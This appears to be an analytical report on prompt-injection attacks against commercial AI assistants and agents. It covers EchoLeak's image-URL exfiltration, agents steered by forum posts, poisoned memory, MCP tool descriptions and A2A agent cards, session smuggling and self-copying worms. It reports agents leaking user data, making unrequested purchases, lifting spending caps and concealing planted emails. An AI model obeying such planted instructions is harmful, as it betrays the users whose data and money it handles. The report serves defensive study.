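A deployed product combines a model with the vendor's detectors, permissions and interface, and an attack on the product tests all of them together. Security researchers regularly attack commercial assistants, usually on accounts they control, and report their findings to the vendor. Other researchers search the web and criminal forums for attacks aimed at real users.

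### EchoLeak

One of the best documented cases is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Aim Security found the flaw and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack step by step in *EchoLeak*.

The attacker only had to send an employee an email that looked like ordinary business and had no attachment. The attacker worded the instructions as a request to the human recipient, and Microsoft's classifier for detecting injections let them through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the retrieval software picked the email as relevant and added it to Copilot's context alongside the employee's own material.

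Copilot could read the employee's mail and any files the employee could access. It couldn't send email by itself, so the attacker needed another way to get data out. The planted instructions had Copilot put the most sensitive details from its context into the web address of an image and include the image in its answer. When the chat window displayed the answer, it tried to load the image, and that request carried the data to the attacker's server.

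Two more safeguards should have prevented this. Copilot's output filter removed links to outside sites, but it missed links written in a less common format. The chat window loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other addresses on request. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

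Reddy and Gujral call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click a link, although they do have to use Copilot. If the attacker had been unable to bypass the list of approved domains, a weaker version of the attack would still have worked when the employee clicked a link in Copilot's answer.

Aim Security reported a CVSS severity score of 9.3 out of 10 for the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. CVSS rates how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow, but not how often anyone has exploited it. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published its advisory on 11 June and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

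The researchers are the only people known to have carried out the EchoLeak attack, so Reddy and Gujral overstate it when they describe it as the first known case of someone weaponising a prompt injection to take data from a production system. EchoLeak leaked data without the user having to click a link, but the method wasn't entirely new. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, which did require a click.

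### Steering web agents through forum posts

EchoLeak took considerable skill. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) investigated how far an unskilled attacker could get. They mainly tested Computer Use, an early Anthropic agent that operates a computer through its screen. They also attacked the browser agent MultiOn, but it went offline before they could measure a success rate.

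Li and colleagues invented a luxury refrigerator, built a convincing website for it and wrote Reddit posts that sent agents to the site. An agent looking for the refrigerator would search the web, find a post and follow its link. On the site, more planted text told the agent to fill in a form that asked for credit card details. (The researchers didn't save anything the agent entered.)

Once Computer Use had reached the post, it gave away the user's card number and address in 10 out of 10 trials. In a second experiment, it downloaded an unknown program from a site the researchers had designed to look suspicious, and ran it, every time. In a third, it logged in to the user's email account and emailed the user's parent to ask for money or card details in 10 out of 10 trials. The simplest posts, with no images and hardly any explanation of why the agent should visit the site, worked best.

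When the researchers gave the agent the site's address directly, the attack failed in all ten trials. They conclude that agents trust established platforms such as Reddit. That may be true, but the direct link also left out the post's instruction to complete the user's request on the other site, which could also explain the failure. Putting the same post on an unknown website would have separated the two explanations.

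With ten successes in ten trials, the true success rate could be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence), which is still very high. But all of those trials began with the agent already on the planted post. Li and colleagues kept their posts off popular pages to avoid catching real users, so the study didn't measure how many agents would find such a post by themselves. The result also comes from an early agent, and Anthropic's 2026 models do far better in the company's own browser tests.

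### The July 2026 findings

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) covers four pieces of research, only one of which, an attack on agents' memory, demonstrates a prompt injection. The article presents all four as examples of a single flaw, but they have less in common than that.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested memory attacks from start to finish, whereas earlier tests often covered only part of the process. They put one hostile email among harmless ones on a real mail server, let the agent process the inbox, and later asked it a question in a new session. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, gave the user no sign that it had, and later acted on that memory.

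The attacker in this test could send only one email and got no feedback. The researchers trained a language model to write it, using their own imitation of a personal agent as the target, much as GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine. On 56 cases kept out of training, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software running Sonnet 4.6.

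These rates are much higher than the 2% to 20% that Zhao and colleagues measured for email attacks on OpenClaw in LivePI. The studies tested different models, and LivePI used fixed templates while this study used a trained attacker. The attack goals probably matter too, because an emailed request to transfer cryptocurrency is plainly suspicious, whereas a personal assistant is supposed to remember facts from its owner's mail. Many of these agents also check the inbox on a schedule while the owner is away, so the owner is even less likely to notice an attack.

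The second finding concerns Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act in the user's browser. It has nine built-in tasks, such as reading Gmail or checking the calendar, which start when the user clicks. Manifold Security found that the extension didn't check whether a person had made the click, so another extension could fake one. The Next Web says any extension can do this, but The Hacker News (2026) says the other extension must be able to run a script on claude.ai. In the default mode, the user still has to approve the task.

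TechRadar (2026) gives the flaw's severity as 7.7, rising to 9.6 for users who let Claude act without asking. Manifold reported it to Anthropic in May and found on 7 July that it still worked. A related flaw had let other extensions send Claude any prompt, and Anthropic had already limited them to the fixed list of tasks. An attacker who fakes a click therefore writes no instructions. Because the request appears to come from the user, training Claude to resist hostile text wouldn't help, but checking the click would.

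The third finding comes from a poisoning attack in which Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep trained a freely downloadable model on ten tainted examples. The model then wrote code with a hidden security hole, even for prompts that weren't in its training data. The attack took about an hour and cost less than £75. The researchers controlled the training, like the dishonest supplier in the NIST taxonomy, so the result doesn't show that ten examples slipped into a large developer's data would have the same effect.

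The fourth case is a risk from product changes, not an attack. The security company PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors for ChatGPT and Claude and saw 931 of them change within six weeks. Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools to 24, and from no tools that can destroy data to four. A company that approved this connector in the spring may now have staff using a much more dangerous version.

### Browser agents and a bank's assistant

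User approval, which can limit Manifold's attack, doesn't always help. In August 2026, the security company Zenity presented PleaseFix, a set of attacks on browser agents. Notebookcheck, a technology site, reports that the attack on Claude in Chrome needed one prepared email and a user who asked for a summary of the inbox. The agent then leaked the contents of the user's Gmail and shared the entire Google Drive with the attacker, who also took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. This worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* (2026) notes that the research didn't confirm widespread exploitation.

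An attacker can also exploit an assistant that cannot move money. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of the assistant at Bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a customer €0.02 and wrote instructions for the assistant in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and presented a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app, where customers have good reason to trust a warning. Blue41, which ran the test and published the account, sells protection for AI agents.

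### Looking for injections on the public web

All of these attackers were researchers. Google searched the web for prompt injections planted by other people and published the results in April 2026 (Brunner, Liu and Pande). Its team searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, for common injection phrases. They then had Gemini judge the intent of the matching text and checked the results by hand. This filtering was necessary because most of the first matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

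Many of the remaining injections had aims other than theft. Some were pranks that changed an assistant's tone, and others asked AI summaries to include useful context. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over their competitors. Some site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one owner's site sent them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several sites with commands to delete the files on a user's machine. Google thought the deletion example it examined was unlikely to work.

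Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the counts, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The archive's size also varies by month, so if Google compared raw counts, a larger crawl could explain part of the rise.

The study's other main finding, that the attacks were crude, partly reflects how Google searched. It looked for stock phrases, such as those telling a model to ignore its instructions, and that kind of search mostly finds attackers who use them. An email like the one in EchoLeak wouldn't match, and neither would much of what Zhang and colleagues' trained attacker might write. Google acknowledges that it could miss uncommon wording. The archive also leaves out most social media.

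Google's evidence indicates that people are experimenting with indirect prompt injection and that more of them may be doing so with bad intentions. The headline of Help Net Security's article on this study and a similar report by the security company Forcepoint makes a stronger claim, that "indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild."

### Websites that ask agents for money

In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns with a clearer criminal purpose. Zscaler sells security products, including ones that detect the sites used in these campaigns.

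In the first campaign, an attacker disguised a site as documentation for a Python library and filled it with keywords so that agents troubleshooting code would find it in searches. The attacker used text hidden from human visitors to tell agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and the site offered payment by card or cryptocurrency. Zscaler traced ten code repositories to the same attacker, each linked to a similar site.

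Zscaler then built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and let it visit the site in a sandbox with no real money. It repeated the test with 26 models. Four paid: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The result counts models rather than attempts, and the agent had fewer restrictions than a careful operator would impose.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as the official one. Two of the 26 models did so. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. No model accepted it when Zscaler also supplied the real site. An operator could apply this finding by giving its agent a list of the real addresses of the services it uses.

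Zscaler ran its tests in a sandbox, though it says they demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. Even a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an agent sent it, because the site showed the same offer to human developers. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, since a few dollars would stay within most agents' spending limits and attract little suspicion.

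### Injection tools for sale

Other criminals are selling tools for attacking agents. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports advertisements on closed forums for software that generates hostile emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions starting at around $150 a month. The invitations exploit calendars that add them automatically, so an agent may read the text before the user accepts.

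Proofpoint sells email security, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but its report is fairly restrained. It hasn't seen criminals use the email technique regularly or on a large scale, and it doubts that an agent would process the hidden text in one of the sample PDFs. It says uptake has been slow because deceiving people still works very well, so criminals have little reason to change their methods. An advertisement also doesn't show that anyone has bought what it offers.

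By October, attackers had started to combine the two approaches. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human reader and an AI assistant. Five days later, *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) warned of such emails on the blog of Malwarebytes, which also sells security software. Adding text aimed at the assistant takes a phisher almost no extra work, since the email is going out anyway.

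### A theft that did happen

On 4 May 2026, an attacker took cryptocurrency worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, the AI model that answers posts on the social network X. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) relies partly on other people's posts, because the attacker's original message is gone.

The wallet came from Bankr, a service that creates one for every X account that interacts with it and lets owners make payments by posting instructions to its bot. The attacker posted a message in Morse code and got Grok to decode it. Grok's public reply contained the decoded text, a payment instruction addressed to the Bankr bot. Because the instruction came from the account that controlled the wallet, the bot sent the tokens.

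Grok had done a harmless translation, and the bot had carried out a valid command from the right account. The mistake was to treat anything Grok wrote as its owner's decision to pay. Bankr's developer said that an earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies for this reason, but that a rewrite of the software had dropped the protection. The developer also said that 80% of the funds had come back, which would leave $31,000 to $40,000 outstanding. A spending limit or a list of approved recipients could have stopped the transfer.

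An agent must not be able to change its own spending cap, because a cap it can raise offers little protection against someone who can influence the agent. In November, PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) described tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies and lifted spending caps.

### Why nobody knows the rate of harm

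| Source | What it counted | Out of how many | Confirmed harm | Sells security products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A 32% rise in malicious injections | 2–3 billion pages a month, with no count of injections | Not measured | Yes, among much else |
| Zscaler | Two campaigns, 11 sites | Number of sites searched not given | None shown | Yes |
| Proofpoint | Four kinds of tool for sale | Number of forums and sellers not given | None shown | Yes |
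| CryptoSlate | One theft | Number of similar wallets not given | $155,000–200,000, of which 80% came back | No |

A demonstration proves that an attack can happen under the conditions the researchers set up. A count of planted text proves that people are trying. To get from either to a rate of harm, one would need to know the expected number of losses in, say, a month:

L = N × e × a × h

Here N is the number of times agents read outside content in a month, e is the share of those readings that include hostile text, a is the share of hostile readings in which the agent acts on the text, and h is the share of those actions that cause a loss. With invented figures of 100 million readings a month, one hostile text per 100,000 readings, a 2% chance that the agent acts on it and a 50% chance that the action causes a loss, there would be 10 losses a month. If attackers made their pages 50 times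 as likely to appear in agents' searches, there would be 500 losses a month, even though the models were as robust as before.

Li and colleagues measured something close to *a* for one agent, and Zscaler's sandbox gives a rough estimate of it for 26 models. Google's search is only indirect evidence about *e*, because agents don't visit pages at random. Operators could calculate *N* and *h* from their own logs. A published figure for even one large product would be more informative than another demonstration.

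Reported incidents can't fill the gap, because they miss some attacks and include losses that haven't been established. Many victims would never know they had been attacked. An EchoLeak victim would have seen a broken image, and someone with a poisoned memory store might see nothing unusual for months. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. Its entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that the campaigns Zscaler found resulted in financial losses, but Zscaler's own report doesn't establish this. A count of losses based on such entries would include this one along with the entry for the Grok-linked wallet, where someone did lose money.

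### Repairing a product and repairing a model

Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for all its customers at once because the flaw was in the software around the model. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that remove certain links and images from incoming mail. They also mention reported options to keep outside emails away from Copilot in some contexts. Similarly, Bankr could restore its block, and Anthropic can add a check on clicks.

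Such repairs close a particular path, but they leave the model as easy to manipulate as before and can't recover data that has already leaked. Vendors also respond unevenly. In July 2026, the security company LayerX showed that it could get six AI browsers to hand over passwords by tricking them into treating the situation as a game. OpenAI fixed its browser, Anthropic's patch reportedly failed, Perplexity declined to act and three smaller companies didn't reply, according to PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* (2026).

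Defenders may not be able to identify an attack path to block when a model has been poisoned. Semgrep's tainted model looked and ran like a normal one, and nobody can find the fault by reading its weights as they could read a program's code. If the publisher withdrew the model, every company that had downloaded it would still have to learn of the problem, replace its copy and check the code the model had written.

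Microsoft's fix worked because every Copilot user depended on Microsoft's servers. A similar fix would not reach stolen weights, because the thief can run them without the developer's servers.

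## Protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other

Microsoft could fix Copilot by itself, but many agents now depend on tools and other agents that different companies run and can change at any time. Two open protocols standardise these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects an agent to tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another.

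A shared protocol saves developers from writing a new connection for every pair of agent and service. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits recently passed 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. But every new connection lets another outsider put text into the agent's context.

### How a tool description becomes an instruction

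In MCP, the application that contains the agent is the host, and each outside service runs a server. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, describe how the host and the servers work together:

1. The user or operator enables a server, and the host connects to it.
2. The server sends a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts.
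3. The host loads these entries into the model's context, sometimes as part of the system prompt.
4. The agent loop then runs as usual, with the host passing each tool call to the right server.

A server's operator can therefore influence the model at step 3, before any tool has run. The server's text comes from an outsider, but it may appear next to the rules written by the agent's operator.

As with installed skills, the model has to follow directions in tool descriptions to use the tools correctly. For example, a payment tool's description might legitimately tell the model to look up the payee first. Suppose Maria adds a weather server whose forecast tool description includes a false rule about how to make payments. The model reads this rule in the same list as the payment tool's description. If it follows the rule, Maria's next payment goes to the wrong account, even if she never asks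 about the weather.

Invariant Labs named this attack "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* on 1 April 2025. Six days later, the company showed how the attack could work against a messaging app.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent connected to two MCP servers. One was legitimate and let the agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a tool that returned a fact of the day.

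When the user approved the second server, its description was harmless. The server switched to a malicious description the next time it started, and the agent's software didn't tell the user. The new description gave a false technical reason for sending all WhatsApp messages to a different number, with the user's chat history attached. The next time the user sent a message, the agent used the legitimate server to send the message and chat history to that number.

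The harm came from the description of the attacker's tool, which the agent never called. Running the attacker's server in a sandbox would therefore not have helped. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, since the agent could already read the messages.

The software showed the user the real tool call and asked for confirmation, but the confirmation box was misleading, so a user could approve the message without noticing the attack. The box showed an unfamiliar phone number instead of a contact's name, and the message looked like a short greeting unless the user scrolled far to the right.

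Two days later, Invariant Labs added a version of the attack that needed no hostile server. The attacker sent the victim a WhatsApp message, which the agent received as a tool result when it listed recent chats. This attack leaked the user's contacts, but Invariant Labs had to adapt the original text to look like part of the chat data. Invariant Labs suggests that models may give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions, perhaps because they are trained on the instruction hierarchy. If so, that training protects users better against strangers' messages than against the tools they have installed.

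### How often poisoned descriptions work

Both demonstrations used a single setup. To measure the problem more widely, Wang, Gao and colleagues collected 353 real tools from 45 public MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases. Each case added one poisoned tool to a server's genuine tools and paired it with a harmless request. An attack counted as successful only if the agent used a genuine tool to do the harm, as in the WhatsApp case.

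The average success rate over 20 model settings was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, and Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off had the lowest, 5.1%. The most effective attacks, which succeeded 46.7% of the time, changed an argument in a call the user wanted anyway, such as the recipient of an email.

Models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When attacks failed, it was usually because the model ignored the poisoned text. In 18.9% of failed attacks, the agent called the poisoned tool itself. The benchmark counts this as a failure for the attacker, but it could be dangerous if the tool's code were malicious.

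Wang, Gao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Their results support this when the added capability comes from reasoning, but not when it comes from size. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for all four Qwen3 models, by 22 to 35 percentage points. But with reasoning on, attacks succeeded less often against the 14-billion-parameter model than the 8-billion one (27.1% versus 41.8%), and less often against the 235-billion model than the 32-billion one (50.6% versus 58.5%).

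Labelling the hostile text as important raised the average attack success rate by only 2 percentage points. But with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the label cut the success rate of attacks that changed arguments from 47.7% to 6.4%. Claude 2 had reacted similarly to a stock phrase in InjecAgent, the 2024 test suite.

Attack texts from InjecAgent succeeded at most 0.1% of the time when placed in tool descriptions on Qwen3-8B, the only model tested this way. Those texts contain a command but no instruction about when to carry it out, which matters in a description that the model reads long before it acts. A good score on injections in tool results is therefore weak evidence that a model resists poisoned tool descriptions.

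All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. The test also stopped at the model's proposed tool call, so it did not measure whether a permission check or an attentive user would have blocked the harm.

### A leak that leaves the task intact

*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies a less visible attack. The user has enabled an attacker's server, and one of its descriptions contains an instruction for the agent to call a logging tool after each task. The agent then sends the attacker the user's request, the name of the server that handled it, that server's response and the agent's own answer. Maria's weather server could collect the details of her electricity bill this way while the assistant paid the bill correctly.

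The researchers tried the attack on four models with five genuine servers, including GitHub's and PayPal's. In two of the 20 model-server combinations, GPT-5 never produced a valid tool call, so the zero success rate there is not evidence that it resisted the attack. In the other 18, the agent made the logging call in 62.64% to 100% of runs. When it made the call, it filled in 76.55% to 95.64% of the fields correctly.

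In 16 of the 18 combinations, the share of tasks completed changed by less than 7 percentage points. An evaluation that checked only whether the user got the right result would have passed most of these agents. The exception was GPT-5. It made the logging call in every run with GitHub's server, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 72.1% to 50.6%, a drop large enough that somebody might have noticed.

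The attack also worked in two real products, Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hu and colleagues tested only one configuration of each, so the result doesn't show how many users were exposed. The four models in the main experiment were released in 2024 and 2025, well before the strongest current models.

Existing defences did little to stop the attack. Against GPT-4o with GitHub's server, it succeeded 62.64% of the time with no defence and between 55.38% and 60.47% of the time with three different defences. Data Sentinel, one of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues had broken, classified all 100 poisoned descriptions as safe. Another detector caught 91 of the 100, but it also flagged 136 of 159 genuine descriptions.

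Those false alarms are hard to avoid because genuine descriptions also include instructions on what a model should do and when. A company might install a legitimate audit tool with similar wording because it wants its agents to log every task. The text alone doesn't show whether the owner wants the log. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that the host should control whether data from one server may go to another, regardless of the tool's description. They didn't test this proposal.

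Some system-level defences also rely on the tool list. CaMeL's planning model never reads emails, but it reads tool descriptions, so a poisoned description would reach the model whose plan the system trusts. CaMeL's checks on who may receive each piece of data could still stop a leak.

### How agents hand work to each other

An MCP server offers tools, while an A2A server offers another agent. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the protocol treats this agent as opaque. The client, the agent that hands over the work, doesn't see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A2A's current version dates from March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body.

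Suppose Maria asks her assistant to find a cheaper electricity contract, and the assistant hands the job to a price-comparison agent at another company.

1. Her assistant fetches the other agent's card, a file that is usually at a fixed address on the company's website. The card gives the agent's name, its skills, the addresses for requests and the type of login it requires.
2. The assistant sends a message describing the job, with a credential that identifies the assistant.
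3. The comparison agent opens a task, which has an identifier and a state, such as "working". For a quick job, it may just answer.
4. If the comparison agent needs more information, it changes the state to "input required" and asks, perhaps for Maria's yearly electricity use. If it needs a credential or an approval, it uses "authorization required".
5. It returns the result, which the protocol calls an artifact, and marks the task as completed.

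Red Hat (2025) explains that the credential travels in the header of the web request, outside the messages the models read. The client obtains it through a separate process that A2A doesn't cover, and the card must not contain it. Keeping credentials out of the messages is sensible because an attacker can't get a model to reveal a password it never sees.

The protocol also requires the remote agent to check each request against the caller's permissions. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) says this check comes before any lookup that might reveal whether a task exists. Another company's assistant therefore can't read Maria's task just by learning its identifier.

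These rules protect the remote agent and its tasks from unauthorised callers. Maria's assistant faces a different danger because it must decide how to handle the card and the questions the remote agent sends back.

### What a signed card proves

Agent cards create the same problem as tool descriptions. A2A has no standard way to match a job to a skill, so the client's model often chooses an agent by reading the names, tags and examples on the agents' cards. Ghumare compares the examples to product copy because they help an agent get chosen. This gives honest companies a reason to write persuasive cards, and a hostile company can add instructions for the client's model to its card.

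Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) simulated this attack. A host agent read the cards of several remote agents to decide which should handle a job, and text in one card could lead the host to send the user's personal data to the attacker. The talk *One Agent to Rule Them All* describes the same weakness, which arises when developers put an outside agent's card into the host agent's instructions.

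A2A lets a company sign its card, and the second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* explains how. The company's software puts the card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or order don't affect the signature, and then computes the signature with a private key. The client checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the card since the company signed it.

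Signing stops an attacker who copies a trusted company's card and changes only the address, provided the client checks the signature and knows which key belongs to the company. But an attacker can sign a hostile card with their own key, and the signature will be valid. A trusted company can also replace a harmless card with a harmful one and sign it. Ghumare writes that the client has to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

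An encrypted connection prevents outsiders from altering messages in transit, and a login shows which account sent them, but neither establishes whether Maria's assistant should follow the instructions in a message.

### Agent session smuggling

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated how a properly connected agent can exploit this. In an attack Unit 42 calls "agent session smuggling", a hostile remote agent adds its own requests to a conversation that the client started for a legitimate reason.

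The victim was a financial assistant that could see a user's portfolio and buy shares. The user asked it for a briefing on AI market news, and it passed the job to a research assistant that the attacker controlled.

In the first demonstration, the research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its system instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. The log has 17 entries between the original request and the final answer, all from the added exchange. In the second, the research assistant presented extra steps as part of processing the request, and the financial assistant bought 10 shares that the user hadn't asked for. The user received the news briefing both times.

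The developers' test interface showed the two agents' conversation, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the briefing. The second attack also depended on the attacker knowing the names of the financial assistant's tools, which the first attack could have revealed.

Unit 42 reports no flaw in A2A itself and hasn't seen anyone use the attack on real victims. It also gives no success rate, so the demonstrations show only that the attack can work. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that defend against such attacks.

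An attacker who controls an agent has an advantage over one who plants text on a web page, which has to work as written. The hostile agent can see how the client answers and, if one line of questioning fails, try another. The protocol permits this because honest agents also need to ask questions. Maria's comparison agent might legitimately ask for her postcode and yearly electricity use. If it then asks for her bank statements to confirm that she can afford the contract, the request comes through the same channel, from the same verified company and in the same task.

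A hostile MCP server could also carry out such adaptive attacks by changing its answers from one call to the next, though A2A makes long conversations more natural. Unit 42 argues that MCP doesn't allow these attacks because its servers usually keep no memory of earlier calls and don't run AI models, but a server's operator can keep records or put a language model behind a tool. Anthropic describes MCP before July 2026 as a stateful protocol. The new version has a stateless core, but the agent's context still holds the earlier results.

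### Borrowed authority and lost origins

When an agent receives a request from another agent, the sender may be acting for the user, for its own operator or for an attacker who has hijacked it. Verifying the sender's name does not distinguish these cases, because the name is the same in all three.

Early experiments found that models trusted other agents too much. Lupinacci and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to get agents to install malicious software. In the first version of their paper, 7 of 17 models installed it when a user asked directly, and 14 did when another agent asked. Some models therefore refused a user but accepted the same request from an agent. These figures count vulnerable models, so they don't show how often each attempt would succeed.

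An attacker can also exploit this trust without controlling any of the agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested systems in which a coordinating agent assigned work to others, including one that could read web pages or files and one that could run code. The researchers planted content that looked like an error message with instructions for a fix. The reading agent reported the error, and the coordinator asked the code-running agent to carry out the fix.

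With GPT-4o, attacks through web pages led to malicious code running in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the software coordinating the agents. The attacks could succeed even when the individual agents resisted injection or refused harmful requests. Each agent did something close to its normal job, with the reading agent reporting what it found and the code-running agent taking orders from the coordinator.

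The attacker's directions reached the agent that could run code as an order from another agent it trusted. This is a confused deputy problem spread across several agents, because the last agent has the dangerous permission but only the first saw where the text came from. A label of origin, like those in FIDES, could preserve that information if every agent passed it on. But an A2A message can contain text, raw data, web addresses or structured data, and the protocol doesn't require a record of where any of this content originated. Developers could add such a record as an extension, though a client would then have to trust a remote company to label its own data honestly.

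GPT-4o and the other models in these studies are now old. Newer models can do much better, but the improvement is recent. On OpenAI's simulated message board, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the improper instructions in 52% of samples, while the later GPT-6 Astra followed none of them.

GPT-5.6 Sol had resisted almost all of GPT-Red's direct injections, but that resistance evidently didn't carry over to the message board. For the same reason, Astra's zero on the message board doesn't show that it would resist an agent that asks one reasonable question after another.

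### Injections that copy themselves

If one agent's output becomes another's input, hostile text can spread between them. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) demonstrated this in *Here Comes the AI Worm* with Morris II, named after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988. They built email assistants that looked up old messages when drafting replies. One assistant stored a hostile email. When the assistant later retrieved it, the model copied the hostile text into a reply, along with private data, and the recipient's assistant stored that reply.

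In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied cooperating agents that pass messages to each other. An outside document contained injected instructions for the first agent to include the hostile text in its output, so that the next agent received it too. Lee and Tiwari proposed tagging each message from another agent, and found that the tags significantly reduced the spread when combined with other defences.

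Both studies used test systems and models from 2023 and 2024, and they don't establish that such worms circulate today. Their lasting contribution is the mechanism, which changes how to interpret an attack success rate. Suppose each infected agent sends the text to *k* others, and each recipient becomes infected and passes it on with probability *q*. The average number of new infections per infected agent is

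R = *k* × *q*

If R is below 1, an outbreak dies out, and one initial infection leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) infections in total, including the first. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of agents to infect. With invented figures of 20 contacts per agent and a 2% success rate, R is 0.4 and the average outbreak has fewer than two infections. At a 10% success rate, R is 2 and the outbreak can keep growing.

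A fivefold rise in the success rate would cause about five times as many losses from ordinary injections, but here it turns a contained worm into a spreading one. Likewise, a moderate improvement in models could stop a worm completely. The formula treats infections as independent, which is optimistic when many agents run the same model, because a text that works on one will often work on the others.

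Limiting contacts also helps. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* recommends dividing agents into trust zones and having each accept instructions only from authorised coordinators. This lowers *k* and keeps an infection from reaching every agent in a company. These limits wouldn't stop the attack by Triedman and colleagues, in which the authorised coordinator itself passed on the hostile order.

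### Current fixes and their limits

The July 2026 version of MCP brings its authorisation closer to OAuth and OpenID Connect, according to a Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement. OAuth is an established web standard for giving software limited access to an account, and OpenID Connect is one for confirming who is logging in. They can keep an intruder from using a server under someone else's name, but they do not prevent a server the user has chosen to connect from sending a hostile description.

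MCP also lets a server label its tools, for example as read-only or destructive. If a label is missing, the default is to assume that the tool may change or destroy data. Labels from an honest server can help the host decide when to ask the user, but a hostile server can label a dangerous tool as read-only. Hosts therefore must not trust labels from untrusted servers, according to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post.

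| Measure | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MCP authorisation | Who may use a server | Whether its tool descriptions are safe to follow |
| MCP tool labels | What the server claims a tool does | Whether the claim is true |
| Signed agent card | That nobody has changed the card since its owner signed it | Whether the owner is honest |
| A2A permission checks | Whether a caller may read or cancel a task | Whether the caller should obey the remote agent |
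| Trust zones | Which agents may contact each other | Whether a permitted request is legitimate |

Some companies go further and tie a card to the software that serves it. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* describes a system that accepts a card only from a program running under the expected account, so a look-alike agent can't use a convincing copy. In its gradual "audit" mode, the system only records a mismatch and still trusts the card. Even in strict mode, the right program could still follow malicious instructions from a web page it has read.

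A2A has rules for permissions that an agent requests partway through a task. Ghumare notes that the "authorization required" state grants nothing by itself, and that an approval for one step must not carry over to later messages. Credentials should also go through a separate channel, because every agent in a chain could read one sent in the messages. These rules would help Maria if the comparison agent asked for access to her bank account, but they help less when it asks an ordinary question and her assistant volunteers the answer.

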